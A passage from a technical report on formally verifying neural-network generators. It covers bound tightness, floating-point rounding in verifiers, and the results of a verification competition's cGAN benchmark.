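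Tightening the bounds may also harm generators more than classifiers. A classifier can give almost constant scores within each class, which makes its bounds tight without reducing its accuracy. A decoder that is constant around a latent vector produces the same image for every nearby vector. To produce different images, it has to stretch latent distances by some minimum factor. Training can bring the computed bound closer to this minimum but not below it.

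Pixel bounds are probably widest for sharp images. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the pixels it crosses change completely, whereas the same shift in a blurred edge changes each pixel only a little. A penalty on the width of the bounds may therefore favor blurry images.

### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but standard 32-bit arithmetic introduces a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ in each operation. A 3 by 3 convolution over 512 channels adds 4,608 products, so the error in one output can reach about 0.0003 times the sum of their absolute values. Rounding can make a bound computed by the verifier slightly too low, and it can also make the network behave differently from the function in the proof, in ways that may depend on the hardware.

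The competition's organisers had this problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. The second rule turned 19 of NNV's reported proofs and 18 of CORA's into errors.

Rounding may not explain all of the contradictions between tools. On one image benchmark, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. NNV also includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results do not show which method produced each verdict.

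Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed version. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points.

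A verifier can account for floating-point rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Among the tools in the 2026 competition, only PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, and only for analyses on a CPU. The claim does not cover the GPU analyses PyRAT uses for large networks, which matter most for image generation.

Rounding is easy to allow for in a small decoder with a large margin. If it moves no pixel of an MNIST image by more than 0.0001, the distance to the original changes by at most 0.003, far below the threshold of 6.4. The errors can grow at larger scales. In a diffusion sampler, later steps can amplify rounding errors from earlier ones. In the semidefinite method, an error of one millionth in the smallest eigenvalue shifts the bound by 0.005 for a network with 10,000 values, but by about 230 for one with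 457 million.

### Generators in the verification competition

The competition's road-scene benchmark, cGAN (conditional GAN), is the closest thing the field has to a regular test of generators. The 2026 version has eight networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, built from convolutions or vision transformers. Their images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

Each network joins a generator to its discriminator, which outputs a realism score and an estimate of the vehicle's distance. The property constrains only the distance estimate. The 21 instances have a total time limit of six hours, an average of about 17 minutes each.

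| Tool | 2025: proved / violated | 2026: proved / violated |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 / 12 | 8 / 12 |
| Vibecheck | – | 8 / 12 |
| PyRAT | 9 / 12 | 8 / 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 / 12 | 4 / 12 |
| NNV | 5 / 11 | 0 / 11 |
| CORA | – | 0 / 7 |
| n2v | – | 0 / 6 |
| nnenum | 7 / 10 | 0 / 1 |

The best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances in 2026, but most of their answers were counterexamples, which a tool can find and check just by running the network. Only four tools in the table proved any properties. NNV and nnenum had proved several a year earlier. The published description of the networks did not change, but the specific instances may have, so the drop does not necessarily mean that these tools got worse.

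The table omits two tools because their results are unreliable. Agate, an early prototype, received 18 penalties. SobolBox searches for violations and reports that a property holds if it finds none, which does not prove the property. In 2026 it reported nine properties as true and ten as false, and received two penalties. Other tools found 12 violations, so it probably missed two of them.

Splitting seems to be essential even with only five inputs. SuperSimple, which uses optimised linear bounds without splitting, settled 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers. Its developer entered it in every benchmark, but it does not appear in the cGAN results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance. This suggests that it timed out on all of them, although it may instead have been unable to handle some of the layers.

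Vibecheck tied for first place on this benchmark and came second overall, and the organisers counted no incorrect results for it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If verifiers have become this quick to write, missing support for particular layers may soon be a minor obstacle. Loose bounds on those layers may take longer to fix because they are a mathematical problem.

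Judging by the published descriptions, only three of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 contain a generative model, and they account for 153 of the 3,618 instances. The same three were the only ones among the 25 benchmarks in 2025. One of them joins the generator of slanted digits from Wu and colleagues to a classifier, and another joins the runway generator of Katz and colleagues to its steering network. In 2026, six tools each settled all 72 instances of the digit benchmark and nine each settled all 60 of the runway benchmark, so neither can still separate the leading tools.

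In all three benchmarks, a second network reduces the image to a few numbers, and the property applies to those numbers. None includes a bound on the image itself, such as a limit on reconstruction error, although the specification format introduced in 2026 could express one.
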